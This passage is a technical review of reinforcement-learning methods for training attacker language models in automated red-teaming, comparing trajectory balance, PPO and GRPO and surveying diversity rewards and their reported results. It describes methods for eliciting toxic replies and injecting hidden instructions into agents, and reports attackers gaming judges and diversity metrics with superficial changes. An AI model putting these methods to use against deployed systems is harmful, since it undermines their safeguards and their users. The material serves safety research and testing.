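Trajectory balance and reverse KL performed almost identically on fresh samples. Trajectory balance did far better only when it learned from samples drawn in other ways, a change that made reverse KL worse on the larger graphs. The two losses ranked the same way in a test on generating molecules. Both tasks used exact, repeatable rewards and small models trained from scratch, so the size of the advantage may differ for language models that attack one another.

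Trajectory balance is therefore not inherently more diverse than PPO or GRPO. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes this criticism of FlowRL, which applies GFlowNet ideas to reasoning models but still minimises reverse KL. When Fawkes and Hartford used standard trajectory balance to tune an image model to draw only even digits, the model drew too many 0s and 6s. If an attacker trained with trajectory balance finds more kinds of attack than one trained with PPO at the same reward and penalty, the cause must be the data, exploration, tempering or optimisation.

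Exploration and tempering often change together with the loss. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, trained an attacker with trajectory balance partly on stored messages and partly on new ones. They wrote many of the new ones at a random sampling temperature between 0.5 and 2, where higher temperatures produce less predictable text. They also used a different score:

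R(x) = exp[(average of log s)/β] × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

Here s is the judge's estimated probability that the target's reply is toxic, and γ separately controls the weight of natural language. Taking the logarithm of s changes the optimum. At β = 0.1, an attack scored 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one scored 0.5 under the plain score, and about 360 times under the logarithm. Comparing this attacker with a PPO attacker rewarded with plain scores would therefore change both the reward and the algorithm.

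Optimisation differs even when the formulas agree. The factor 2/β is 20 at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.005, so the same learning rate can produce very different step sizes. Fawkes and Hartford report that small values of β can make the loss and its gradients explode, and they rescale the loss to prevent this. GRPO also departs from J because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. In a group of 16 with one success, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the KL penalty has only about a quarter as much weight relative to the reward.

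### Why the age of the data matters less to trajectory balance

The trajectory balance loss sets a separate condition for each message x, that p_θ(x) equals R(x)/Z. Checking it requires the message, its stored reward, and its probability under the current attacker and the reference model. The check doesn't depend on where the message came from or how likely that source was to produce it. Changing the source therefore changes how often training checks each condition, but not the solution that meets all of them.

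This guarantee holds only if the source gives every relevant message some chance of appearing, which no real buffer does. Suppose a buffer holds only claims of approval. The attacker can reduce the loss to zero by generating those messages in the right proportions, because Z offsets any error in their total probability. The loss therefore doesn't determine how often the attacker should claim approval rather than invent a legal duty.

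A policy gradient instead estimates an average over the current attacker's own messages, so it has to reweight older ones by the ratio of their new probability to their old one, the *importance ratio*. For a whole message this is a product over tokens. If each of 100 tokens has become 5% more likely, the ratio is about 130, and a few such messages dominate the update. PPO and GRPO avoid the product by using a separate ratio ρ for each token and maximising

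min[ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A]

where A is the advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with its nearest limit. If a successful message has A = 1 and a token's ratio has risen to 1.3, the expression is stuck at 1.2 and the token no longer contributes to the update. When a stored success is already more likely than when the attacker wrote it, training on it again soon does nothing.

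A stored success that the attacker has abandoned fares little better. If a token's ratio has fallen to 0.1, the minimum is also 0.1, so the token gets a tenth of its original weight. That weight is correct for estimating a fresh-sample gradient, in which a rare message hardly counts, but it undermines the main reason for storing rare successes, which is to make the attacker produce them again. With trajectory balance, by contrast, the push towards a message grows as the message becomes less likely. If the attacker's share of legal-duty messages has fallen to 0.0001 while the optimum is 0.24, and the other terms are correct, the bracket in the loss is about −7.8, whichever version of the attacker wrote them.

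Fawkes and Hartford trained language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, using data that was 50 training steps old. Standard GRPO was unusable at that delay, and an improved version of PPO gave inconsistent results across models. Their own losses, which include a rescaled form of trajectory balance, trained the models without importance ratios or clipping. Because the rewards were exact and the problems did not change, the test shows that these losses work with old outputs but leaves open whether they work with outdated rewards.

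### How fresh sampling loses a kind of attack

The optimum for the refund bot at β = 0.1 keeps both strategies that work nine times in ten, but an on-policy attacker may still lose one of them. Lochab and colleagues describe how this happens without a KL penalty. When a policy samples K outputs for a task, a strategy with probability π appears about Kπ times. Every success in the group gets the same advantage, so the total update toward a successful strategy is proportional to how often it appears, and common strategies pull further ahead with each update. Once π is well below 1/K, a strategy will probably not appear at all, and it loses probability as the others gain it. In a small simulation with three correct answers that started equally likely, GRPO still collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which.

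The advantages in GRPO show how this works for attacks. With 16 attacks on a goal, of which a share m succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each failure −√(m/(1 − m)):

| Successes in 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total over successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |

Training can reinforce a common attack more than a rare one even when both succeed. Suppose a group has eight successes, of which seven are near-copies claiming a manager's approval and one invents a legal duty. Each gets an advantage of +1, so the claims of approval together get seven times the weight of the legal duty. They also share most of their wording, so an update that makes one of them more likely tends to make the others more likely too. The only success in a group gets a large advantage, which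 seems to favour rare attacks, but this effect mostly occurs early in training. In Tava's three earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage in the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% in the last three.

A useful strategy can have a negative average advantage. If 80% of a group's attacks succeed, the standard deviation is 0.4, and a strategy that works half the time has an average advantage of about (0.5 − 0.8)/0.4 = −0.75. Training then suppresses the strategy, although it still reveals a fault in the bot.

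*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found a related bias on mathematics problems. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct solutions that were already likely, but rarely raised the probability of the least likely correct solutions in each group.

Large batches reduce the risk of missing a strategy but don't remove it. Tava's experiments use 1,536 attacker messages per update. If each message has a 0.001 probability of using a particular kind of attack, the chance that none of them uses it is 0.999^1536, or about 21%. For a probability of 0.0001, the chance is about 86%. Both figures assume that the attack is equally likely for all 96 goals. For a single goal with 16 messages, the chance of missing the 0.001 attack is about 98%. An attack also has to succeed to gain weight. If the 0.001 attack works half the time, the chance that an update contains no success from it is 46%.

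An attack isn't lost just because it is missing from one batch. If its probability stayed at 0.0001 through 24 such updates, it would have about a 97% chance of appearing at least once. But its probability can keep falling in the meantime. The KL penalty counteracts the fall, and its correction per sampled copy grows as the attack becomes rarer. However, the number of copies falls faster than the correction per copy grows, so the total correction from fresh samples still shrinks towards zero. A replay buffer avoids this problem for any attack that the attacker has found at least once, but only exploration or outside examples can help with attacks it has never found.

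### What the theory leaves open

The derivations treat r(x) as a known number, but an attacker gets only a noisy estimate of it, because the target may answer the same message differently each time and the judge makes mistakes. At β = 0.1, scoring a message 0.9 when its true reward is 0.1 multiplies the message's weight at the optimum by about 3,000. On-policy training scores a message again each time the attacker generates it, so random errors tend to average out, though consistent ones do not. A replay buffer reuses the original score, including any error, every time the program draws the message. Lee and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging the judge's log scores over several replies to each message, but each additional reply requires another query. The theory doesn't determine whether those queries would be better used on new messages.

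Errors in Z also matter more with stored data. On fresh samples, an error in Z cancels out on average and only adds noise, but on stored samples it does not cancel. If log Z is too high, every stored message looks too likely, so training lowers the probability of all of them, including the successful ones. Estimating Z from each batch avoids having to learn it, which has been unstable in practice, but the estimate is noisy when there are few messages per goal.

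Results about the optimum don't establish how many updates or queries an attacker needs to get near it. An attacker that stops training early may be narrow because its first successful strategy became more likely before the others appeared. Yun and colleagues observed this pattern in attackers trained with trajectory balance and a replay buffer, which still concentrated on attacks that were easy to find. They attribute this to a lack of exploration in regions where reward is hard to obtain, and a loss that can be trained on any data does not provide that exploration.

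A reward based only on success ranks strategies by how reliably they work. If one message is much more reliable than another that works one time in five, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 almost never sends the weaker one, under both trajectory balance and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Keeping the weaker message requires a stronger penalty, a reward that treats all messages above some threshold as equally good, or a separate reward for differing from other messages.

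## Experiments that add diversity rewards to on-policy training

Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways to reward an on-policy attacker for variety as well as success. Many of these methods keep a record of past attacks, but only to measure how new an attack is. The attacker still learns only from fresh attacks, so each update needs new queries, and the record doesn't help it relearn a working strategy it has abandoned.

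### Diversity within a batch

In an early test, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train GPT-2-large to write prompts that make GPT-2-xl, a larger model of the same family, produce toxic text. The reward combined the judge's confidence that the output was toxic with the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in a batch, which were taken from GPT-2-xl's internal representations. With prompts from two attackers trained this way, 31% of GPT-2-xl's outputs were toxic on average, compared with less than 1% without any prompt. When the team removed the diversity term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text.

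This differs from the collapse that theory predicts, in which an attacker settles on something that works. The attacker may have exploited an error in the training judge, which recognised only 76% of toxic sentences, since a separate classifier did the final count. Or it may have collapsed before it found any success. Either way, the diversity term affected both whether the attacker worked and how varied its prompts were. The evidence is thin, because it comes from two runs with the term and apparently one without. Even with the term, the prompts repeated words and phrases and kept to a few sensitive topics.

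A reward for distance within the batch also doesn't penalize repetition across batches. An attacker can send the refund bot the same sixteen dissimilar messages in every batch and earn the full diversity reward each time.

### Novelty compared with all past attacks

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, closed this gap by comparing each attack with every earlier attack from the same training run. Their attacker p maximises

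E[r(x) − λ_E log p(x) + λ₁ B₁(x) + λ₂ B₂(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where r(x) is the judge's score and the λs are fixed weights. The term −log p(x) is larger for messages that the attacker was unlikely to write, and its average is the attacker's entropy. The other two terms are novelty rewards, computed over the set X of all attacks so far:

B₁(x) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU_X(x, n)

B₂(x) = −Σ_{x′ ∈ X} cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

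B₁ penalises runs of n words that also occur in earlier attacks, for several values of n. B₂ penalises similarity in meaning to earlier attacks, measured using φ(x), the embedding of x. Both rewards shrink when the attacker repeats itself, so the total reward for an attack gradually falls even if it keeps working.

The attacker was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 137 million parameters, trained with PPO. In one task it added a few words to the start of a film review so that another GPT-2 would continue it with toxic text. In the other it wrote instructions for two models tuned to follow them, the larger of which was Dolly-v2-7B. Over three runs per method, the curiosity-driven attacker produced more diverse attacks than plain PPO on both tasks, except against one target, where plain PPO's few successes were also varied. It succeeded about as often as plain PPO on the film reviews and more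 often on the instructions. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful instructions are harder to find, so exploration helps more there.

A stronger KL penalty increased diversity but reduced attack success, and no penalty strength matched the curiosity-driven attacker on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 also increased diversity, but much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding distance and left Self-BLEU unchanged. The novelty rewards had a larger effect, and combining all the terms gave the highest diversity.

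The experiment provides limited evidence about the diversity of strategies. It measured diversity with Self-BLEU and embedding distance, which the novelty rewards also optimise. The team computed both measures over all attacks from the training run, so an attacker that switched from one strategy to another would score as diverse even if it could no longer use the first by the end. The useful output of such a method is therefore the log of attacks from the run, since the final attacker may be much narrower.

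Some of the successes that the judge counted may also be false alarms. Against LLaMA2-7b-chat, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, the attacker found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes. The four examples in the main text are polite but muddled replies. In one, the target tells someone who asked about being a doctor that a language model cannot become one, and the judge gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The number of false alarms among the 196 is unknown.

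### Success as a constraint

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, changed both the novelty reward and how training uses attack success. They argue that comparing an attack with the average of all past attacks becomes less effective as the history grows. Suppose the refund bot has received 10,000 similar claims of a manager's approval, and the attacker finds an odd message whose cosine similarity to each of them is 0.1. After the attacker has sent 100 copies of that message, the next copy's average similarity to the history is (10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1) / 10,100, or about 0.11. The attacker can keep repeating the message with almost no loss of reward.

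To fix this, they compare each attack with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the attacker has sent 16 copies of an attack, the next copy has a similarity of 1 and earns the lowest possible novelty reward.

The second change is to make the judge's score a constraint instead of the objective. The attacker maximises diversity while keeping its average score above a threshold, such as 0.7. During training, the program raises the weight on success when the average is below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above. Once the weight settles, the attacker is again maximising a weighted sum of success and diversity, so a tester could in principle find the same weight by trial and error. Using a constraint avoids that search and adjusts the weight as the attacker changes. The constraint applies to the average score, not to each attack, so it doesn't make all attacks above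 the threshold equally valuable.

The experiment largely copied the set-up of Hong and colleagues, with a small instruction-tuned GPT-2 model as the target. To allow comparison at similar success rates, Zhao and colleagues also retuned the older method's weight on success. In these results, higher diversity scores mean more variety:

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Wording diversity (reversed Self-BLEU) | Mean embedding distance |
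|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity, success weight 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, success weight 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Switching from plain PPO to either of the other methods gives by far the largest gain in diversity and barely lowers the success rate. Accepting a lower success rate after that mostly makes the wording more varied. When the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate fell from 87% to 44%, its wording score rose from 0.57 to 0.83 while its embedding distance stayed the same.

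In an ablation, adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method raised embedding distance to 0.39 at a success rate of 48%. This increase is about two thirds of the difference between the curiosity method and DiveR-CT at a similar success rate, so the nearest-neighbour reward seems to account for more of the improvement than the constraint does.

The constraint has a clearer advantage when the target changes. Against two better-defended Llama chat models, the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate dropped sharply at its usual weights, because weights that suited an easy target let novelty dominate on a hard one. Setting DiveR-CT's threshold to match plain PPO's success rate still produced more diverse attacks. The constraint also reduced exploitation of the judge. When a second classifier not used in training scored the attacks, plain PPO's success rate fell much more than DiveR-CT's.

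### Varied goals and repeated attempts

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) supplied some variety in advance, whereas a novelty reward leaves the attacker to discover it. A language model first wrote thousands of goals, each with its own test of success, such as whether the reply explains a particular crime. The attacker received a goal and a simple example attack, and earned more reward for an attack that succeeded and stayed fairly close to the example. Since the examples differed, this discouraged the attacker from using the same message for every goal.

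Attacks on different goals still tended to follow the same pattern. The team therefore had the attacker make several attempts at each goal in sequence. It saw its earlier attempts and whether they had worked, and it earned a reward for differing from the most similar of them:

R_div = 1 − max_t sim(φ_style(x_t), φ_style(x))

To compute φ_style, the program finds the directions in embedding space along which the goals in the batch vary, and removes those directions from each attack's embedding. If the batch contains goals about refunds and passwords, for example, the difference between the two topics should no longer affect φ_style, and what remains should mainly reflect how the attack is made. The separation is approximate because topic and approach may share some directions.

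The program multiplied the separate rewards instead of adding them, so an attack that failed earned almost nothing, even if it was new. Adding the rewards could still have given that attack credit for being new.

In the main comparison, attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 tried to get prohibited content from GPT-4 Turbo. There were 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals, and the team trained each type of attacker three times. OpenAI's general moderation classifier decided whether an attack had succeeded:

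| Attacker | Attack success rate | Embedding diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, given one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goals and examples, single attempt | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Repeated attempts | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated attempts, style reward | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

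Varied goals and examples increased diversity more than the curiosity reward did, and repeated attempts increased it further. The style reward raised style diversity to 0.48, from 0.31 for the single-attempt attacker, while the success rate fell by ten percentage points. With only three runs, the curiosity reward's spread of 0.42 means that one run mostly failed. This test measured the trained attackers on new goals at a sampling temperature of zero, so it did not count variety during training or from random sampling. That may partly explain why the curiosity reward did worse here than in its original paper.

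The success rates include attacks that didn't achieve their assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only attacks that did, the success rate was 15% for single attempts and 3% for repeated attempts. Half of the success reward came from the general classifier, and the attackers had mostly learned to satisfy that half by eliciting whatever prohibited content was easiest to get. The problem didn't arise in a second task, in which the attacker hid instructions in web pages or tool outputs that the target would read. In that task, the whole success reward came from a test specific to each goal. Single attempts succeeded 32% of the time and repeated attempts with the style reward 35%, with style diversity of 0.56 and 0.62 respectively. These differences are within the variation between runs.

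Varied prompts can also help keep attacks diverse without a diversity reward. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained an attacker based on the language model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 36,220 prompts. Each prompt combined a general goal chosen by the researchers with a specific instance of it and a suggested disguise for the request, both written by a larger model. The success rate rose from 34% to 85% on goals used in training, and from 21% to 29% on new kinds of goal, where a different set of automated detectors judged success. The successful attacks were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's, and they tended to use the suggested disguise. The variety of strategies therefore came largely from the prompts, and an attacker trained this way may be limited to strategies the larger model suggested.

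### Five methods in one codebase

Small differences between PPO implementations can change the results, so comparing methods across papers is risky. In the RedRFT benchmark, Zheng and colleagues reimplemented five methods on the same PPO code: plain PPO, a reward for varied target replies, the curiosity reward, DiveR-CT and CALM. CALM, their own earlier method, rewards novelty after every token instead of once per attack. Like Hong and colleagues, they attribute the reward for varied replies to Casper and colleagues, whose paper instead describes a reward for distance between the attacker's prompts. The poor results of that baseline therefore don't necessarily apply to Casper and colleagues' method.

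The combined score multiplies each attack's toxicity by its diversity and counts only attacks that are toxic enough and not gibberish. None of the five methods scored above 0.5. Because the diversity factor is a negative logarithm with no natural upper limit, the score is better suited to ranking methods than to judging how far they fall short. Zheng and colleagues also tried a sixth method, which used their own diversity measure as the training reward. It beat the curiosity reward and DiveR-CT by a wide margin on the film-review task, though some advantage was expected because that measure is also a factor in the score.

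Rewarding novelty at each token worked about as well as rewarding it for the whole attack. Token-level rewards are much more frequent, which might help on harder targets, but the benchmark did not include any.

DiveR-CT did better than the curiosity reward, and Zheng and colleagues credit its constraint for the improvement. However, their version constrained only gibberish, not success, and it also used the nearest-neighbour reward. In Zhao and colleagues' ablations, constraining gibberish instead of penalising it made little difference, so the nearest-neighbour reward is at least as likely an explanation.

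Collecting 256 attacks before each round of training gave more stable results than collecting 64 or 32, because a larger sample represents the attacker's behaviour more accurately, but it also requires more queries to the target per round.

In Zheng and colleagues' test of the curiosity reward, removing the KL penalty alone hardly changed the score, but removing both the penalty and LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights, made it much worse. This suggests that something has to limit how far the attacker moves from its starting point, and that LoRA can do this by itself, although Zheng and colleagues describe both as necessary. All the experiments used GPT-2 as both attacker and target, with attacks of at most ten tokens, which is too short for most of the longer scenarios that attackers use on current models.

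### How attackers satisfy diversity rewards

An attacker model can raise its diversity score without changing how its attacks work, and several teams have observed this. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, which uses GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. These attackers succeeded on 98% of test cases against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. In a separate analysis, the researchers added four diversity rewards, some based on tokens and others on meaning. Measured diversity rose, but the attacker often achieved this through superficial changes, such as different capitalisation or irrelevant text at the start.

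Changes of this kind are the easiest way to earn the diversity reward. If claiming a manager's approval works on the refund bot nine times in ten, switching strategies risks losing the success reward, while adding an unrelated sentence about the weather risks very little. GRPO can strengthen this tendency when the program adds the two rewards. Once every attack in a group succeeds, they all receive the same success reward, and the diversity reward alone determines which ones the update favours.

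OpenAI's team encountered similar padding and added a length penalty. They also found that the curiosity baseline's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, although they scored higher on diversity metrics than attacks from plain reinforcement learning. Blocking one shortcut to a higher diversity reward leaves others open. A length penalty doesn't stop the attacker from varying capitalisation, and an encoder that ignores capitalisation may still respond to a change of topic in the opening words.

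Without a diversity reward, RL-Hammer often converged on a single template that worked for any goal. Wen and colleagues note that someone could discard the attacker model and use the template alone. But separate training runs converged on different strategies, one deferential in tone and another commanding. Training several attackers independently might therefore produce more real variety than rewarding one attacker for diversity, but each run needs its own queries, and nothing prevents two runs from finding the same strategy.

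Diversity rewards can also destabilise training. Padmakumar and colleagues added one that rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from a fixed set generated by the untrained model. In one configuration with Qwen3-8B as the target, the success rate fell slightly on training goals but rose on new goals, and successful attacks became more diverse. In another, with Gemma-3-12b-it as the target and the settings that had worked best without the diversity reward, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. They weighted success and diversity equally and lacked the compute to test other weights, so tuning might prevent the collapse.

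With this reward, an attacker could find one message far from everything in the fixed set and repeat it forever at full reward, which a growing history would prevent. That didn't happen in the successful run, where the attacks became more varied by embedding distance. But when the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any new features in those from the attacker trained with the reward.

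### Entropy bonuses and the KL penalty

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, studied collapse at an earlier stage, before the attacker has found anything that works reliably. When a defence blocks nearly every attack, GRPO repeatedly reinforces the few that happened to succeed. The attacker's token entropy falls, its messages become alike and it stops exploring. The KL penalty might seem to prevent this, since it has two parts:

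KL(p ‖ p_ref) = −H(p) + H(p, p_ref)

H(p) is the attacker's entropy, so the first part rewards unpredictable output. H(p, p_ref) is the cross-entropy, which measures how unlikely the attacker's messages are under the reference model. The second part therefore pulls the attacker back towards messages the reference model would write, nearly all of which fail against a strong defence. Yin and colleagues keep only the first part.

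The refund example shows how an entropy bonus changes the optimum. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the optimal shares were 3% pleas of hardship, 73% claims of approval and 24% invented legal duties. With an entropy bonus of the same strength and no pull towards the reference model, each kind's share is proportional to exp(r/0.1). The shares become 1% pleas and 49.5% for each of the other two, because the higher probability that the reference model gives to claims of approval no longer has any effect. But the calculation treats each kind as a single message. In real text, a hundred equally likely wordings of one claim have the same entropy as a hundred equally likely strategies.

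When successes are rare, an unrestricted entropy bonus dominates the update and pushes the attacker towards random text. PISmith therefore applies the bonus only when entropy falls below a cap, for example 0.5, and makes it stronger when the average reward is low. It also multiplies the advantage of each success by up to about five when successes are rare.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 examples and tested it on 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist hidden instructions. They then removed each component in turn:

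| Training method | Success rate of a single attack |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes, no entropy bonus | 9% |
| Entropy bonus, no extra weight on successes | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

Giving extra weight to rare successes helps little on its own, perhaps because it makes the attacker converge even faster on the first attack that works. RL-Hammer reached 48% on the same benchmarks. It removes the KL penalty entirely because its developers found that the penalty slowed learning and limited the success rate. To deal with rare successes, it trains on an easy target alongside the defended one.

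These results are largely compatible with RedRFT, where removing the penalty made little difference. A GPT-2 target is easy to attack, so an attacker can succeed while staying close to the reference model, but it has to move much further from that model to succeed against a defended target.

PISmith shows that maintaining entropy can greatly increase the attacker's success, but its main tests don't measure how many strategies the attacker ends up with. The entropy bonus used by Bullwinkel and colleagues added only superficial variety. PISmith's bonus may have helped the attacker find one effective strategy it would otherwise have missed, which would suit a tester looking for the strongest attack.

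### Which repairs change the strategy

The best evidence of a change in strategy comes from methods that specify what the attacker should vary. Padmakumar and colleagues suggested disguises for the attacks, while Beutel and colleagues showed the attacker its earlier attempts and excluded topic from the comparison between them. People who read the attacks from Beutel and colleagues' method also saw more change between attempts. Suggesting disguises reduces diversity and stability little, but it restricts the attacker to strategies that someone has already listed. Repeated attempts can go beyond a list, but they lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points in the OpenAI experiment, and results varied considerably between runs.

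General novelty rewards reliably change wording and usually increase embedding distance, but the teams that read the attacks found little real gain in diversity despite the higher scores. On easy targets, these rewards barely lower the success rate and sometimes raise it, because the attacker explores more. On well-defended targets, a fixed weight on the novelty reward can reduce success sharply, and a badly chosen one may ruin the training run. Comparing attacks with their nearest neighbours and adjusting the weight automatically both help, although DiveR-CT's advantage in embedding distance at equal success rates was small.

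None of these experiments counted the strategies among successful attacks at matched success rates and then checked whether the strategies the attacker had abandoned still worked. Some novelty rewards may therefore preserve more strategies than readers noticed in small samples, or an attacker may have already found the only strategies that worked on its target. The experiments do show that on-policy training can avoid the most extreme collapse, in which an attacker sends nearly the same message every time.

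## Direct comparisons of on-policy and off-policy attackers

Lee and colleagues tested whether an off-policy attacker finds more attacks than an on-policy one. They trained on-policy attackers with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, and with PPO plus the novelty reward of Hong and colleagues. They trained the off-policy attacker with trajectory balance, the GFlowNet loss. The attackers had no set goals and earned a reward for any reply that the judge scored as toxic. In the main tests, the attacker was the smallest GPT-2 model. Two of the five targets, a version of GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, had little protection. The other three, Gemma-2b-it, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had been trained to refuse harmful requests.

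The GFlowNet attacker performed much better than the other attackers, but it differed from them in so many ways that the result is weak evidence about off-policy learning itself.

### How the GFlowNet attacker learned

Each training step used either new messages from the attacker or old ones from the replay buffer, with equal probability. The program also varied the sampling temperature for new messages. Sampling at temperature T makes a token's probability proportional to p(v)^(1/T), where p(v) is its normal probability. If two words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer word's probability rises to 0.25 at T = 2 and falls to about 0.01 at T = 0.5. Trajectory balance can learn from such messages without the reweighting that a policy gradient would need.

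Once this training was over, the program filtered the collected attacks. It kept those that passed one threshold for the toxicity of the target's replies and another for how natural the message looked to the reference model. It then went back to the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate the remaining set of attacks D, by minimising

L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ_{x ∈ D} log p_θ(x)

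This is ordinary supervised training, which papers on the method call maximum likelihood estimation (MLE). It uses the GFlowNet attacker only to collect examples. Minimising L also minimises the forward KL divergence from the collected attacks to the attacker being trained. This objective is mode-covering, and the samples it needs come from the log of the GFlowNet run.

The supervised stage also changes how often the attacker uses each kind of attack. In the refund example, pleas of hardship, which work half the time, made up only 3% of attacks at the optimum for β = 0.1. If the log contains 100 different pleas, 100 claims of approval and 100 invented legal duties, and all pass the filter, the supervised attacker learns to use each kind a third of the time. But a filter that requires a success rate above 50% would remove every plea, and a log full of near-copies would train the attacker to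 repeat itself.

### Results against Gemma-2b-it

Lee and colleagues trained each attacker against Gemma-2b-it, had it write 1,024 attacks, and sent the same attacks to ten other targets. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over five runs, for Gemma-2b-it and four of the ten:

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70B | Gemma-7b-it | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
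| Untrained model shown examples | 18.31% | 8.13% | 20.34% | 24.89% | 25.48% |
| Supervised training on known attacks | 3.94% | 0.17% | 2.08% | 1.22% | 6.26% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.57% | 5.15% | 13.21% | 14.74% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then supervised stage | 85.16% | 27.39% | 52.01% | 67.84% | 66.63% |

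The REINFORCE attacker had the highest success rate on Gemma-2b-it and the least variety, because it wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt worked on Mistral and failed completely on the other nine new targets. Since the transfer test effectively tried only one prompt on each target, these figures depend heavily on which prompt the attacker converged on.

PPO with the novelty reward failed in the opposite way. None of its attacks on Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat had a toxicity score above 0.2, so it had no successful attack to collapse onto. Its attacks on Llama-2 were highly varied, with a mean cosine distance of 0.85.

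The GFlowNet attacker on its own did worse than an untrained model given some examples, both on Gemma-2b-it and on nine of the ten new targets. It did much better on GPT-2 and Dolly, with both a high success rate and high diversity. Lee and colleagues suggest that its success rate fell on the protected targets because they rarely gave toxic replies, so the attacker rarely received rewards.

Only GFlowNet training combined with the supervised stage produced attacks that were both successful and diverse on the protected targets. To check that the diversity didn't come from failed attacks, Lee and colleagues grouped 10,000 attacks into bands by toxicity score and found that diversity was high within every band. In another test, 65% of the attacks from an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

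### What the supervised stage contributed

Against Gemma-2b-it, the supervised stage raised the success rate from 11.57% to 85.16% without further reinforcement learning. This was possible because even an attacker that rarely succeeds finds many successful attacks over a long run. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, GFlowNet training produced 9,021 attacks that passed the filter. An attacker trained to imitate them succeeded 62.71% of the time, with a mean cosine distance of 0.68.

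Lee and colleagues tried the same procedure with the PPO attacker on Llama-2, but it had collected no attacks that passed the filter, so there was nothing to imitate. They conclude that a diversity-seeking method such as GFlowNet training is crucial for collecting the examples. The ablation supports only the narrower claim that this PPO attacker, with these settings, could not collect them. It doesn't show what the supervised stage would do for an on-policy attacker that had found some successes. A test on GPT-2 and Dolly, where PPO did find working attacks, would have been informative. REINFORCE could also be tested, because it may have generated many different successful prompts before it converged on one.

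A sweep over β gives the best evidence that the supervised stage matters in its own right. Lee and colleagues trained GFlowNet attackers with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and with β = 1. Their score uses the logarithm of the judge's probability, so at β = 1 an attack scored 0.9 gets 1.8 times the weight of an equally natural attack scored 0.5. This ratio rises to about 360 at β = 0.1 and about 3 × 10²⁵ at β = 0.01. As expected from these ratios, the GFlowNet attackers either succeeded often and lost much of their diversity, or stayed diverse and seldom succeeded. When the researchers applied the supervised stage to the attacks found in each run, the resulting attackers were both successful and diverse at nearly any β. The supervised stage filters attacks by pass or fail instead of weighting them by a steep reward, so the exact value of β no longer matters much.

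A stored collection of attacks is also useful when the target changes. Lee and colleagues took the attacks collected against Gemma-2b-it, had the judge rescore them on a new target's replies, and repeated only the filtering and supervised training. This worked considerably better than sending the old attacker's messages to the new target. Rescoring still requires queries, but it avoids a second round of reinforcement learning. Developers of an on-policy attacker could do the same if they logged its attacks.

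The two-stage procedure also works with newer models. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B to attack Gemma3-4B. Supervised training on known attacks gave a success rate of 8%, and adding the procedure's GFlowNet and supervised stages raised it to 79%. The mean cosine similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which the researchers still consider too high. They did not measure the two stages separately or train an on-policy attacker, so their result does not show why the procedure works.

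### Safety tuning with each set of attacks

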